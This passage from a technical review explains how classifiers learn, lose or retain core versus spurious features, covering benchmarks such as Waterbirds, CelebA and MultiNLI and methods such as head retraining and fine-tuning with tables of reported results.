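In the linear model, the error after these steps approaches the lowest possible for almost any combination of noise levels, if the frozen part is large enough to contain the core signal. The table gives worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds with a new head. The last column is for principal components of the ImageNet features, without training the extractor on Waterbirds.

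| Flipped labels | Standard training | Freeze then Train | ImageNet features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| 2% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.6% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| 8% | 88.5% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

The researchers used only two groups, defined by the background, so these figures are not comparable with most others for Waterbirds. Standard training improves on the ImageNet features with up to 4% noise and does worse than them from 6%, which fits the theory's prediction of a change at 5%. The noisy labels used for the new head can't explain the decline, because the results in the last column come from the same labels and stayed at about 93%.

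The last column also shows that, at high noise, Freeze then Train does no better on this data set than the ImageNet features alone. Its main contribution here is therefore to keep what pretraining had already supplied. Standard training started with a good version of the core feature and made it worse.

The threshold was less clear on CelebA. The researchers removed many of the dark-haired women so that predicting hair color from gender would be wrong for only 6% of the training images. Even with 10% of the labels flipped, standard training improved on the ImageNet features by half a point, and Freeze then Train averaged only 0.3 points more than standard training. On Dominoes with pretrained networks, the effect of standard training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12, depending on the two noise levels. Averaged over 25 combinations of noise levels, Freeze then Train reached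 78.1% in the worst group, about four points more than standard training.

Label noise did more damage to methods that give extra weight to misclassified examples in the hope that they belong to the minority. With 10% of the labels flipped, two such methods scored 78.6% and 77.8% on Waterbirds, about ten points below standard training, even with new heads. Many of the examples they emphasised were presumably just mislabelled.

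Ye and colleagues also tested domain generalization without added noise, fitting the new head to images from the test domain, as Rosenfeld and colleagues had done. Freeze then Train averaged 79.4% on Office-Home, compared with 76.6% for standard training, and gained 2.4 and 2.3 points on two other benchmarks. Standard features can evidently support a respectable result in a new domain and still lack something that a partly frozen extractor provides.

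### Core features that take longer to compute

Nobody can say exactly how much harder it is to recognize a truck than a digit in Dominoes. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) replaced the pictures with strings of +1s and −1s so they could set the difficulty of each feature. Some entries determine the core feature, others determine the spurious feature, and the rest are irrelevant.

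The researchers used two kinds of feature, parity and staircase. A parity feature is the product of its entries, so all but one of the entries together give no information about the answer. Its difficulty for gradient descent grows exponentially with the number of entries. A staircase feature adds up the first entry, the product of the first two, the product of the first three and so on, and depends on whether the total is negative. A network can learn it one step at a time, so its difficulty grows much more slowly. The researchers think this is closer to how networks learn from real data.

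For parity features, the gradient at the start of training already favours the simpler feature by a large margin. Once the network makes the best possible use of the spurious feature, the gradient towards the core feature shrinks further. Compared with training on data without the correlation, it is multiplied by

4λ(1 − λ)

where λ is the share of examples in which the two features agree. This gives:

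| Agreement λ | Remaining gradient towards the core feature |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% |

The 95% row matches the toy version of Waterbirds, where the push towards the bird fell from 0.5 to 0.095. The formula assumes that the network has not yet learned any of the core feature. It also helps explain the jump between 99% and 100% on Dominoes, because the network can still learn the feature from a small gradient if training lasts long enough.

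The experiments mostly agree with this. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the correlation made little difference up to about 80%, but above that the time needed to learn the core feature rose steeply. Simpler spurious features caused longer delays, probably because the network learns them sooner, so the gradient is reduced for more of the training. A spurious feature almost as complex as the core one still slowed learning considerably. But even at a 99% correlation, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

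With a fixed training set, the delay in learning the core feature can become permanent. In parity experiments with 20,000 examples, many runs ended with a poor core feature, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. The network may memorize the remaining examples before it finds the rule. A small network can also have too few neurons left to learn the core feature. Under simplifying assumptions, Qiu and colleagues show that neurons devoted to the spurious feature later receive no gradient towards the core feature, so they remain devoted to the spurious one.

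### When a new head is enough for complex features

This separation between core and spurious neurons also allows a new head to work. In the parity experiments, the head's average weight on core neurons was 1.6 times its average weight on spurious neurons. Refitting the head to balanced data raised this ratio to 57. For the staircase features, refitting raised it from 1.8 to 17.

They found a similar separation in image networks. On Waterbirds, a head fitted to predict the bird gave substantial weight to 135 neurons, and a head fitted to predict the background gave substantial weight to 72. Only six neurons were in both groups. The separation is cleaner than in Le and colleagues' skin lesion network, where some neurons responded to the lesion in some images and to the patch in others. But fitting two heads shows only which neurons are useful for each prediction, so a neuron that the bird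 head uses may also respond to the background.

Shifting weight to the core neurons helps less if those neurons have not learned enough. Qiu and colleagues built two harder tests to show this. Hard Staircase has 60,000 examples. Its core feature has 14 steps, and its spurious feature has 10 steps and agrees with the core feature 90% of the time. Each Hard Domino image pairs a cat or dog, the core feature, with a car or truck, the spurious feature, which matches the label in 95% of the images. The table shows their correlations converted to accuracy, averaged over groups of equal size.

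| Test | Standard training | Same extractor, new head | Network trained without the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Staircase | 78.0% | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Hard Domino | 68.8% | 77.5% | 85.0% |

A new head closes 30% of the gap on Hard Staircase and a little over half on Hard Domino. In both cases, the correlation is incomplete and the spurious feature is fairly hard to learn. A core feature can therefore be partly missing under the same 95% correlation as in Waterbirds.

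Methods that look for minority examples among an early network's mistakes also had trouble on these two tests. They assume that the network learns the spurious feature first and the core feature later, but here it learned both at once, so its mistakes did not reliably show which examples were in the minority.

Pretraining changed the results on images. The simplicity of the spurious feature and the strength of its correlation with the label hardly affected pretrained networks on ordinary Dominoes and Waterbirds. Qiu and colleagues write that networks trained on Waterbirds from random weights do not learn the core feature at all. That is probably too strong, since such a network reached 73% accuracy on minority images when Chew and Wang gave it a new head.

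### Image pairs that CLIP encodes almost alike

Pretraining can also fail to produce needed features. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), a paper on the visual weaknesses of language models that accept images, describes a way to search for such gaps in CLIP. The researchers ran images from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, another large collection, through both CLIP and DINOv2. They kept pairs of images whose vectors had a cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They used DINOv2 as the reference because it learned from images without text, and earlier work had found that it captures more visual detail.

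Such gaps probably arise because CLIP was trained to match images with captions. Captions rarely mention details such as which way an animal is facing, so preserving these details does little to improve the match. A language model that receives an image only through CLIP cannot recover details that CLIP has dropped.

A high cosine similarity between two images' vectors suggests that a feature is missing but does not prove it. Two vectors of length 1 with a similarity of 0.95 are still 0.32 apart, compared with 0.89 at a similarity of 0.6. A linear head could separate the closer pair just as widely with weights about 2.8 times as large. CLIP's vectors also occupy a narrow cone, so any two images have fairly similar vectors.

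Similarity between vectors is also uncertain evidence that a feature is missing, because easy features can dominate the measure even when the vectors contain a hard one. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both the easy and the hard feature of their binary strings. The similarities between its vectors for different inputs closely matched those in a network trained on the easy feature alone. A firmer test would be to fit a head on CLIP's vectors to detect the particular difference between the images, such as the direction an animal faces, and check whether it works on new ones.

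### Conditions that recur

In nearly all the training experiments where the core feature was missing or weak, the network had another way to fit the labels. On Dominoes with total correlation, the digit alone was enough to fit them. In Shah and colleagues' noisy data, the simple feature explained 95% of the labels, and the network memorised most of the rest. The percentage of exceptions alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a network will learn the core feature.

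The core feature was usually also the slower one to learn. At 100% correlation, networks still learned the core feature for the 7s and 9s but not for the vehicles, although the digit in the top half was equally informative in both cases. In Ye and colleagues' linear model, by contrast, the core feature can be learned less well than the spurious one simply because it is a weaker predictor of the training labels.

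Most of the networks that never acquired the feature had started from random weights. When pretraining had supplied the feature, as on Waterbirds, it was weak only after training on noisy labels had damaged it. A pretrained network is therefore unlikely to lack the feature on ordinary Waterbirds. The risk should be greater with specialised images that look little like the pretraining data, especially if there are few of them and the core feature is subtle.

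To measure how much is missing in such a case, researchers need a reference network trained on the same number of examples but without the correlation. Qiu and colleagues' reference network scored 7 and 7.5 points higher than the new heads on their two hard tests. Researchers can't train such a network for most real data sets, because they have too few examples that break the correlation.

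## Whether further training keeps or destroys core features

A network can lose a core feature it has learned. Ye and colleagues found that training on Waterbirds with very noisy labels left a network with worse bird features than ImageNet pretraining had given it. Researchers can test whether ordinary training does the same by fitting new heads to the extractor at different points in training and comparing their accuracy.

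### New heads early and late in training

Izmailov and colleagues tracked standard training in this way. On every data set, worst-group accuracy with a new head came close to its best within five epochs (passes over the training data) and then stayed roughly constant, even where the original head got worse. They trained for 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 on CelebA, so the core features had plenty of time to fade.

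The contrast is clearest for methods that give extra weight to rare examples. The table shows worst-group accuracy at the point in training that scored best on the validation data and at the end of training.

| Data set and training method | Original head, best point | Original head, end | New head, best point | New head, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, classes sampled equally | 76.8% | 46.1% | 89.6% | 88.3% |
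| CelebA, groups sampled equally | 83.7% | 49.1% | 89.8% | 85.4% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 90.6% | 66.3% | 91.1% | 90.4% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 90.7% | 68.5% | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| CivilComments, classes sampled equally | 78.9% | 63.4% | 76.9% | 78.5% |
| CivilComments, group DRO | 80.4% | 70.6% | 77.3% | 80.2% |

The original heads lost between 10 and 35 points. With new heads, the largest loss was 4.4 points, on CelebA, and on CivilComments the later networks did better than the earlier ones. Nearly all the deterioration was therefore in the head. The loss on CelebA is larger than the variation between runs, so the extractor probably got somewhat worse there. Sampling the four groups equally shows the network each of the 1,387 blond men about 29 times per epoch, which may encourage it to memorise them.

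The spurious feature does not necessarily gain from longer training either, since gender became harder to decode from many of the CelebA networks.

Data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, sometimes mattered more than the length of training. On the satellite images, blending pairs of images lowered worst-group accuracy with a new head from 42% to 30%. On Waterbirds, covering a random rectangle of each image with grey also made the learned bird features worse. Izmailov and colleagues suspect this is because the rectangle often hides the whole bird but seldom the whole background. The network trained on satellite images may never have learned the features it lacked, so its low score does not show that training destroyed them.

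### How fine-tuning can distort features

The main argument that further training damages core features comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They compare two ways to train a pretrained network on a new task after adding a new, randomly initialised head. The first freezes the feature extractor and fits only the head, while the second, full fine-tuning, trains all the layers together. They compare the results on new data like the training data (in distribution) and on data of a different kind (out of distribution).

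Their theory uses a network with two linear layers. A matrix B turns the input x into features, and a head v turns the features into a prediction, v·Bx. If rᵢ is the error on training example i (the true value minus the prediction), one step of gradient descent on the squared error changes the extractor by

ΔB = 2η · Σ rᵢ v xᵢᵀ

where η is the learning rate. The damage then arises as follows.

1. Take an input u at right angles to every training input. Each product xᵢᵀu is zero, so ΔB·u is zero, and the features of u never change.
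2. The features of the training inputs do change. With a random head the errors are large at first, so these features can change a lot.
3. Meanwhile, the head adapts to the changed features of the training inputs.
4. At test time, the network applies this head to u, whose features are still the old ones, and gets the wrong answer.

Suppose inputs have two entries, the extractor computes a single feature, and the true rule is y = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Pretraining has supplied the perfect extractor (0.6, 0.8), which needs only a head of 5. All the training inputs are (1, 0), so they contain no information about the second entry. With very small steps, the three ways of training end up here:

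| Training | Head | Extractor | Prediction for (1, 0), true value 3 | Prediction for (0, 1), true value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 4 |
| Full fine-tuning from a head of 0 | 1.68 | (1.78, 0.8) | 3 | 1.34 |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 4 |

Full fine-tuning fits the training data perfectly by enlarging the first entry of the extractor, which leaves the head far too small for the second entry. Stopping earlier would not help, because the head grows steadily from 0 to 1.68 and never gets close to 5.

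This happens because the head and the extractor change together. In this example, the square of the head minus the square of the extractor's first entry stays at −0.36 throughout training. If the head reached 5, the first entry would have to be about 5.04, and the network would predict about 25 for the training input instead of 3. So at every point in training, the network must be wrong about at least one of the two inputs.

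Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for extractors with many features. If the pretrained features are good and the test data include directions outside the training data, the out-of-distribution error of full fine-tuning stays above a positive lower bound throughout training. The bound grows with the mismatch between the initial head and the correct one. But full fine-tuning does better in distribution, because it can correct small faults in the pretrained features that changing the head alone cannot.

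In the example, a new head could not undo the damage, even if researchers fitted it to both kinds of input. The best such head would predict about 3.99 and 1.79 instead of 3 and 4. But this extractor has only one feature, and an extractor with 2,048 entries has much more room to keep an old feature alongside a changed one.

### Fitting the head first

The third row of the table shows the remedy, which is to fit a head on the frozen extractor and then fine-tune the whole network starting from that head. The errors are already small when the extractor begins to change, so its features need to change less. Kumar and colleagues prove that this avoids out-of-distribution error when the pretrained features are perfect, though in that case fitting the head alone would be enough. They could not prove a similar result for imperfect features.

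They then tested the three methods on ten shifts between training and test data, using pretrained networks that included CLIP.

| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Head only | Head first, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution, average | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Out of distribution, average | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| DomainNet, from sketches to other styles | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
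| Satellite images, from North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10 to a close copy of it | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

Fitting the head first gained about 1 point in distribution and 10 points out of distribution over full fine-tuning. DomainNet alone accounts for 2.5 points of the out-of-distribution gain. Its training set has only about 20,000 images, and full fine-tuning did worse there than fitting the head alone even in distribution (84.5% against 89.4%), so a shortage of data may partly explain the gain. The last row shows that full fine-tuning does better than a frozen extractor when the test images closely resemble the training images. It can also do better when the pretrained features are poor.

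Two further tests support the proposed mechanism. Choosing the stopping point and learning rate with out-of-distribution data raised full fine-tuning only to 61.3%, still below the 67.1% for the head alone. The researchers also measured how far the feature vectors moved on a task with 17 kinds of animal. The average movement was 0.0188 for animals like those in training and 0.0167 for other varieties, and fitting the head first reduced both figures to about 0.001. The order is as predicted, but features for the other varieties moved almost 90% as far as those for the familiar ones, whereas in the linear model the features of inputs at right angles to the training data do not move at all.

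These results are compatible with those of Izmailov and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Kumar and colleagues fitted heads only to the original kind of data, so low accuracy could mean either that the features were gone or that the head no longer suited them. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted heads to images from the new domain, including on DomainNet, and found that fine-tuned features worked well there. Much of what full fine-tuning appears to destroy may therefore be recoverable with suitable data. However, Behnia and colleagues found a similar risk in small language models, where further training on narrow data harmed a good model unless its body was frozen.

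Fitting the head first also does not remove a spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, an ordinary head fitted to the biased images relies on the background even when the extractor was never trained on those images. The method may protect the bird feature during fine-tuning, but it starts from a head that gives this feature too little weight.

### Class balancing, network size and spread-out groups

How much harm fine-tuning does can depend on details that researchers seldom discuss. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, studied the effect of balancing the classes, which requires only ordinary labels. In CelebA, for instance, people who are not blond outnumber blond people 5.7 to 1. They compared discarding examples from the larger class, sampling the smaller class more often, and giving the smaller class's examples more weight in the loss.

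LaBonte and colleagues trained for longer than usual, until the networks fitted the training data almost completely. With the second and third remedies, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training and ended no higher than without balancing. They think that the networks overfit the rare group within the smaller class, such as blond men, because they train on the same few examples repeatedly. Well-timed early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse.

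Discarding examples avoided this on CelebA, where it raised the share of blond men in the training data from 0.9% to 2.9%. It did harm on Waterbirds, where landbirds are the larger class and cutting them to the number of waterbirds reduced the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. The best approach there was to discard landbirds until there were two for every waterbird, then sample the two classes equally, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%. A similar mixture was best on CivilComments, at 77.6%, while discarding alone was best on CelebA, at 74.1%.

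Larger networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy when the researchers balanced the classes suitably, across sizes from 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, extra size made no difference to that accuracy or lowered it.

All these accuracies come from the networks' own heads. The collapse on CelebA resembles the one in the first row of Izmailov and colleagues' results, where sampling classes equally lowered the original head's accuracy by 31 points and a new head's by about one. The architectures differ, but the resemblance suggests that LaBonte and colleagues' networks also kept the core features.

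They also measured how widely each group's feature vectors spread in that group's direction of greatest variation. In every data set, the minority group was more spread out than the majority group of the same class, except in one run on CelebA. A more spread-out group can have more errors even when both groups are equally far from the decision boundary on average. If the average distance is 2, about 2% of examples fall on the wrong side when the standard deviation across the boundary is 1, and about 9% do when it is 1.5. The measure does not show whether a core feature is missing, because the extra variation may be unrelated to the label.

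### Language networks

On MultiNLI, fine-tuning supplies much of the core feature and strengthens the spurious feature less. Izmailov and colleagues measured each feature by the worst-group accuracy of a new head trained to predict it. Fine-tuning raised this accuracy for the spurious feature, the presence of a negation word, by 23 points in BERT-Large but only 2 points in DeBERTa-Large. The core feature gained about 20 points more in each network.

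They also fine-tuned BERT-Base with increasing weight decay. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Weight decay | Relation between sentences, original head | Relation between sentences, new head | Negation word, new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 74.6% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 66.0% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 23.4% | 39.9% | 66.0% |
| 30 | 15.2% | 28.9% | 59.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the two new-head scores were 37.4% and 69.9%. At a weight decay of 3, the core feature was weaker than at 0, while the negation word was easier to decode than ever. This fits the idea that training under weight decay keeps the simpler feature. At a weight decay of 30, both features were below their levels before fine-tuning, so training had destroyed information that pretraining supplied.

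Such a strong penalty also cut ordinary accuracy from 82.3% to 57.0%, so a developer would notice the problem. With no penalty or a mild one, the core feature was in good condition. These networks are classifiers and are small by current standards, so the results may not apply to large models that generate text.

### Corrections that leave the extractor alone

The surest way to keep a feature is to stop training the extractor. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces MARLA, which freezes the extractor and also allows the head to change in only a few directions.

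1. Train a network in the standard way on 80% of the training data and freeze it.
2. Run the other 20% through it. If the network gives the true label of example i the probability pᵢ, weight that example in proportion to exp(γ(1 − pᵢ)), where the setting γ controls how much the difficult examples count.
3. Find the k directions in which the weighted feature vectors vary most, and collect them in a matrix V.
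4. Keep the original scores and add a correction, AᵀVᵀe(x), where e(x) is the feature vector. Fit only A, using the same weights.

With γ = 5, an example whose true label gets a probability of 0.1 counts about 55 times as much as one whose true label gets 0.9. For a ResNet-50 with two classes and k = 20, the correction has 40 adjustable parameters, compared with 4,096 weights in a full head.

The researchers tested MARLA on seven data sets, including Waterbirds, CelebA and medical records. Without any group labels, it had the highest worst-group accuracy on five data sets of the methods they compared, and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. It improved on standard training by 6.1 points on intensive-care records, where standard training reached 72.1%, but by only 0.9 points on a registry of heart patients, where standard training reached 93.3%.

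When the original head is linear, the corrected classifier is another linear head on the same extractor, so any gain must come from information the extractor still encodes after standard training. Restricting the correction to a few directions limits overfitting but can exclude the core feature, which may not lie in the directions where the difficult examples vary most.

*FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) also freezes a pretrained model, one that handles text together with images or sound. It adds small trainable modules inside the model's layers, grouped by kind of evidence, such as meaning or visual appearance. A written instruction sets how strongly each group acts, so the same model can classify a film mainly by its plot or mainly by the look of its poster. The paper reports that the model's reliance on each kind of evidence shifted as instructed. This is weaker evidence that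 the features were there from the start, because the added modules can compute new features and the training included labels built from the spurious evidence.

### Making the extractor resist a biased head

Keeping the core feature is not enough if someone later fits a new head to biased data. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, tested this on CelebA by freezing extractors and fitting new heads to the original biased training set. They also developed a penalty that makes the extractor less sensitive to the spurious feature:

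(1/C) · Σ ‖μ(c, 1) − μ(c, 0)‖² / d

Here C is the number of classes, d is the length of the feature vector, and μ(c, s) is the average vector of the examples with label c and spurious feature s. On CelebA, the penalty pulls the average vector of blond men towards that of blond women, and does the same for people who are not blond. The penalty requires gender labels during training.

The first three columns of results give worst-group accuracy for hair colour. The last gives overall accuracy for a linear classifier that predicts gender.

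| Training of the extractor | Original head | New head, biased data | New head, balanced data | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.9% | 40.0% | 83.3% | 93.2% |
| Standard with penalty | 54.6% | 44.6% | 81.3% | 80.0% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 81.3% | 92.5% |
| Group DRO with penalty | 88.0% | 64.1% | 84.4% | 72.2% |

Without the penalty, a biased head did about as badly on the group DRO extractor as on the standard one. This agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that group DRO mainly improves the head. Adding the penalty to group DRO raised the biased head's score by 23 points. With balanced data, the scores differed by no more than the variation between runs, so the penalty did not noticeably harm the hair-colour feature.

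A classifier could still predict gender with 72.2% accuracy. This is well above what guessing would achieve, since about 57% of the people in CelebA's validation set are women. Two groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways, and a classifier can use those differences.

The protection was also mostly temporary. When Deng and colleagues trained the whole network for another 30 epochs with the standard method and no penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.0% to 44.4%, close to the 42.6% of the group DRO network that had never had the penalty. The benefit lasted better in networks whose heads came from DFR, which ended at 63.5% if they had earlier had the penalty and 43.7% if they had not, although the 63.5% varied greatly between runs. These scores come from the networks' own heads, so they show that the bias returned, but not that the hair-colour feature disappeared. A standard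 network that scores 43.9% with its own head still reaches 83.3% with one trained on balanced data.

The penalty harmed other features. The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict other attributes from the frozen extractors, with and without the penalty. The last column gives the largest loss among the six training methods they tried.

| Attribute | Strength of correlation with gender | Change with group DRO | Largest loss |
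|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 0.79 | −20.6 points | −29.6 points |
| Heavy makeup | 0.68 | −15.3 points | −20.8 points |
| Young | 0.44 | −3.6 points | −7.2 points |
| Attractive | 0.30 | −8.9 points | −13.2 points |
| Black hair | 0.11 | −3.4 points | −9.9 points |
| Mouth open | 0.10 | −0.3 points | −13.2 points |

Some loss is unavoidable for lipstick and makeup because they are good clues to gender. But one of the methods also lost 13 points on whether the mouth is open, which has little to do with gender.

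Results were also mixed when Deng and colleagues fitted heads to the frozen extractors for a new task, predicting smiling. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6% with group DRO, but lowered it with three of the other five methods. An extractor that has become less sensitive to gender for one task may therefore be a worse starting point for the next. Zhang and Bottou's rich representations are meant to avoid this problem.

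## How much information it takes to choose the right features

Even when a rich extractor's output vector contains the core feature, training the head to rely on it requires information about which feature is the core one. Biased data may not contain that information.

### Two features that agree on every example

Suppose every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. Then the images and labels are the same whether the task is to name the bird or the background. A training method that uses only this data produces the same network for both tasks, and that network cannot be right for both when a bird appears on the other background. More images or a held-out set with the same correlation would not help.

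In the toy version of Waterbirds, the score of every training image now depends only on the sum of the two weights, so these three heads have the same training loss:

| Head (w_c, w_s) | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0, undecided |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1, wrong |

A penalty on squared weights favours the middle head, but only because both entries are the same size. If the background entry were ±3, the smallest head that gives every training image a score of 1 would be (0.1, 0.3), and a waterbird on land would score 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If instead the bird entry were ±3 and the background entry ±1, the same image would score 0.8. The penalty favours the feature with the larger entry, whether or not that feature determines the label.

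Training examples that break the correlation give evidence about which feature is the right one, but using that evidence still requires an assumption. Assuming that the right feature is the one that better predicts the training labels works on Waterbirds, where the bird is a better predictor than the background, but fails on ColoredMNIST, where colour is a better predictor than the digit's shape. Every repair therefore needs something beyond the biased data, either extra labels or a guess about what spurious features are like.

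### Group labels, class labels and the first network's mistakes

DFR needs the most extra information, a group label for every held-out example. Class-balanced retraining, which LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar proposed in 2023, needs only the ordinary class labels. It fits the new head to held-out data in which each class has equal weight.

Balancing the classes gives rare groups more weight but does not remove the correlation. After the classes in CelebA's training set are balanced, men still make up only 5.7% of the blond people, and a rule that labels every woman blond and every man not blond would be right for 71% of the weighted examples, compared with 50% for guessing.

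Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), by Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), uses the first network's mistakes as a substitute for group labels. It runs held-out examples through the trained network and refits the head, weighting example i in proportion to

β · exp(−γpᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the first network gave to the correct label, β is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class, and γ sets how much extra weight mistakes get. With γ = 4, an example with pᵢ = 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of an example from the same class with pᵢ = 0.9. The examples must be new to the network, because it fits its training images almost perfectly, so nearly all of them would get the same weight.

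Suppose 95% of the held-out waterbirds are on water, with p = 0.9, and 5% are on land, with p = 0.1. The choice of γ then determines how much of the class's weight goes to the waterbirds on land:

| γ | Weight of the waterbirds on land |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 8 | 97% |

The method reduces to class-balanced retraining at γ = 0 and nearly reverses the original bias at γ = 8. A good value depends on how rare the minority is and how badly the network does on it, so researchers usually choose γ by worst-group accuracy on validation data, as Holstege and colleagues did when they tested the method. This means the method needs group labels again. AFR also doesn't distinguish a waterbird on land from a mislabelled landbird. Ye and colleagues exposed this weakness in similar methods by flipping labels.

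*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2024) presents EVaLS, a method intended to remove this last use of group labels.

1. Split the validation data at random into two parts. From each class in the first part, take the k examples with the highest loss and the k with the lowest.
2. Fit a new head to these examples.
3. Use the first network's predictions to divide the second part into two sets in which the predictions relate to the labels as differently as possible. Split each set by label.
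4. Choose the k whose head does best on the worst of the resulting sets.

The high-loss examples stand in for the minority and the low-loss ones for the majority. A variant, EVaLS-GL, uses real group labels to choose k. The table compares worst-group accuracies, some of which Ghaznavi and colleagues took from earlier papers.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | MultiNLI |
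|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 66.4% | 47.4% | 18.7% | 64.8% |
| EVaLS | None | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% | – |
| AFR | Choosing settings | 90.4% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 73.4% |
| EVaLS-GL | Choosing settings | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% | 75.1% |
| DFR | Fitting the head and choosing settings | 92.9% | 88.3% | 79.6% | 74.7% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the methods that don't use group labels for fitting achieve most of DFR's improvement. UrbanCars is different because it has two spurious features and the available labels cover only one of them.

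EVaLS has no result on MultiNLI because its third step fails there. On the data sets with strong spurious correlations, the share of minority examples differed by an average of 29 percentage points between the two sets that the method created. For two of the three MultiNLI classes, it differed by one or two points, so performance on the worst set was a poor guide to performance on the worst group. The method relies on the first network having learned the shortcut, so that its errors can be used to find the exceptions, which would not exist if the correlation were total. Ghaznavi and colleagues do not claim to identify spurious features from the data alone.

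### Why retraining on imbalanced data seemed to help

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar had also reported that a new head improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data used to train it were a random part of the training set, with the same imbalance between groups. They called this a "free lunch". If they were right, fresh images would be enough to repair a head, without any information about groups.

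Hill and colleagues first hypothesized that fitting a new head to held-out examples helps minority groups because of neural collapse, in which long training tends to pull the feature vectors of each class towards the class average. The majority groups dominate these averages, so a head fitted to the collapsed features would be biased. The features of held-out examples do not collapse, so a head fitted to them might approach a max-margin solution that copes better with the minority.

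The measure of collapse was the ratio of the spread of the vectors within classes to the spread between classes. This ratio should approach zero, but it did not on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. It dropped early and then stayed roughly constant, and it was similar on training and held-out data.

This test apparently measures the ResNet-50's feature maps before average pooling, since its image vectors have 100,352 (2,048 × 49) entries. This is a weakness because the head uses the 2,048 pooled entries, which could collapse more than the maps do.

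The evidence did not support the second half of the hypothesis either. After ten times the usual number of steps, the new head had still not reached the max-margin solution. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

They then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority's, separately for the training data and the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, the standard networks also trained on the held-out examples. A new head gave a clear improvement only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when they were worse balanced. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached the same size, so an equal balance was not always best.

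The benchmarks in their ordinary proportions gave the same result. On all four data sets, retraining the head without any balancing either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of standard training. On MultiNLI, where the classes are balanced from the start, standard training beat every version of retraining.

Two details of the earlier experiments explain most of the improvement that seemed to require no group information. On CelebA and CivilComments, the first network had trained with the smaller class sampled more often, which damages its original head, so the new head was compared with an unusually weak baseline. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, whose creators had already used group information to balance the backgrounds.

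A new head takes little compute to train, but its gains come from information about the groups, which can be supplied by labels, a balanced dataset or a weighting that happens to favour the minority. The extractor may still hold the core features, but retraining the head from scratch on equally biased data is not enough to make it use them.

Retraining has one advantage that Hill and colleagues had not expected. When a network had been trained with an unsuitable form of class balancing, a new head trained on class-balanced data raised its accuracy to that of the best form. Balancing a small held-out set is also much easier than balancing all the training data. In a few combinations on CelebA and CivilComments, the new head beat every standard network by at least one standard deviation, which better balance alone does not obviously explain.

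### Whitening and the price of a feature

Whitening adds an assumption about variance but no labels. The max-margin head keeps the sum of its squared weights as small as possible. If the feature vectors have variance λ along a direction, the head needs a weight of v/√λ to give the scores a spread of v along that direction, which adds v²/λ to the sum. For v = 1, a direction with variance 9 adds 0.11, while one with variance 1 adds 1.

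High-variance features therefore take little information to use, and Holstege and colleagues argue that spurious features tend to have high variance. Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights also favors high-variance features. Whitening gives every direction a variance of 1, so each takes the same amount of information, v².

They also worked out what a whitened head does in a model with one core entry, one spurious entry and more entries of pure noise than there are examples. Their formulas give these contributions to the score when both features are equally clean, with noise a tenth as large as the signal:

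| Agreement of the spurious feature with the label | Core contribution | Spurious contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 99% | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 100% (limit) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Multiplying the spurious entry by ten would not change any of these numbers, which is the purpose of whitening. In the last row, the two contributions are equal, so a bird on the wrong background would score zero. Whitening can remove the advantage a background gets from its high variance, but it cannot be used to identify the core feature.

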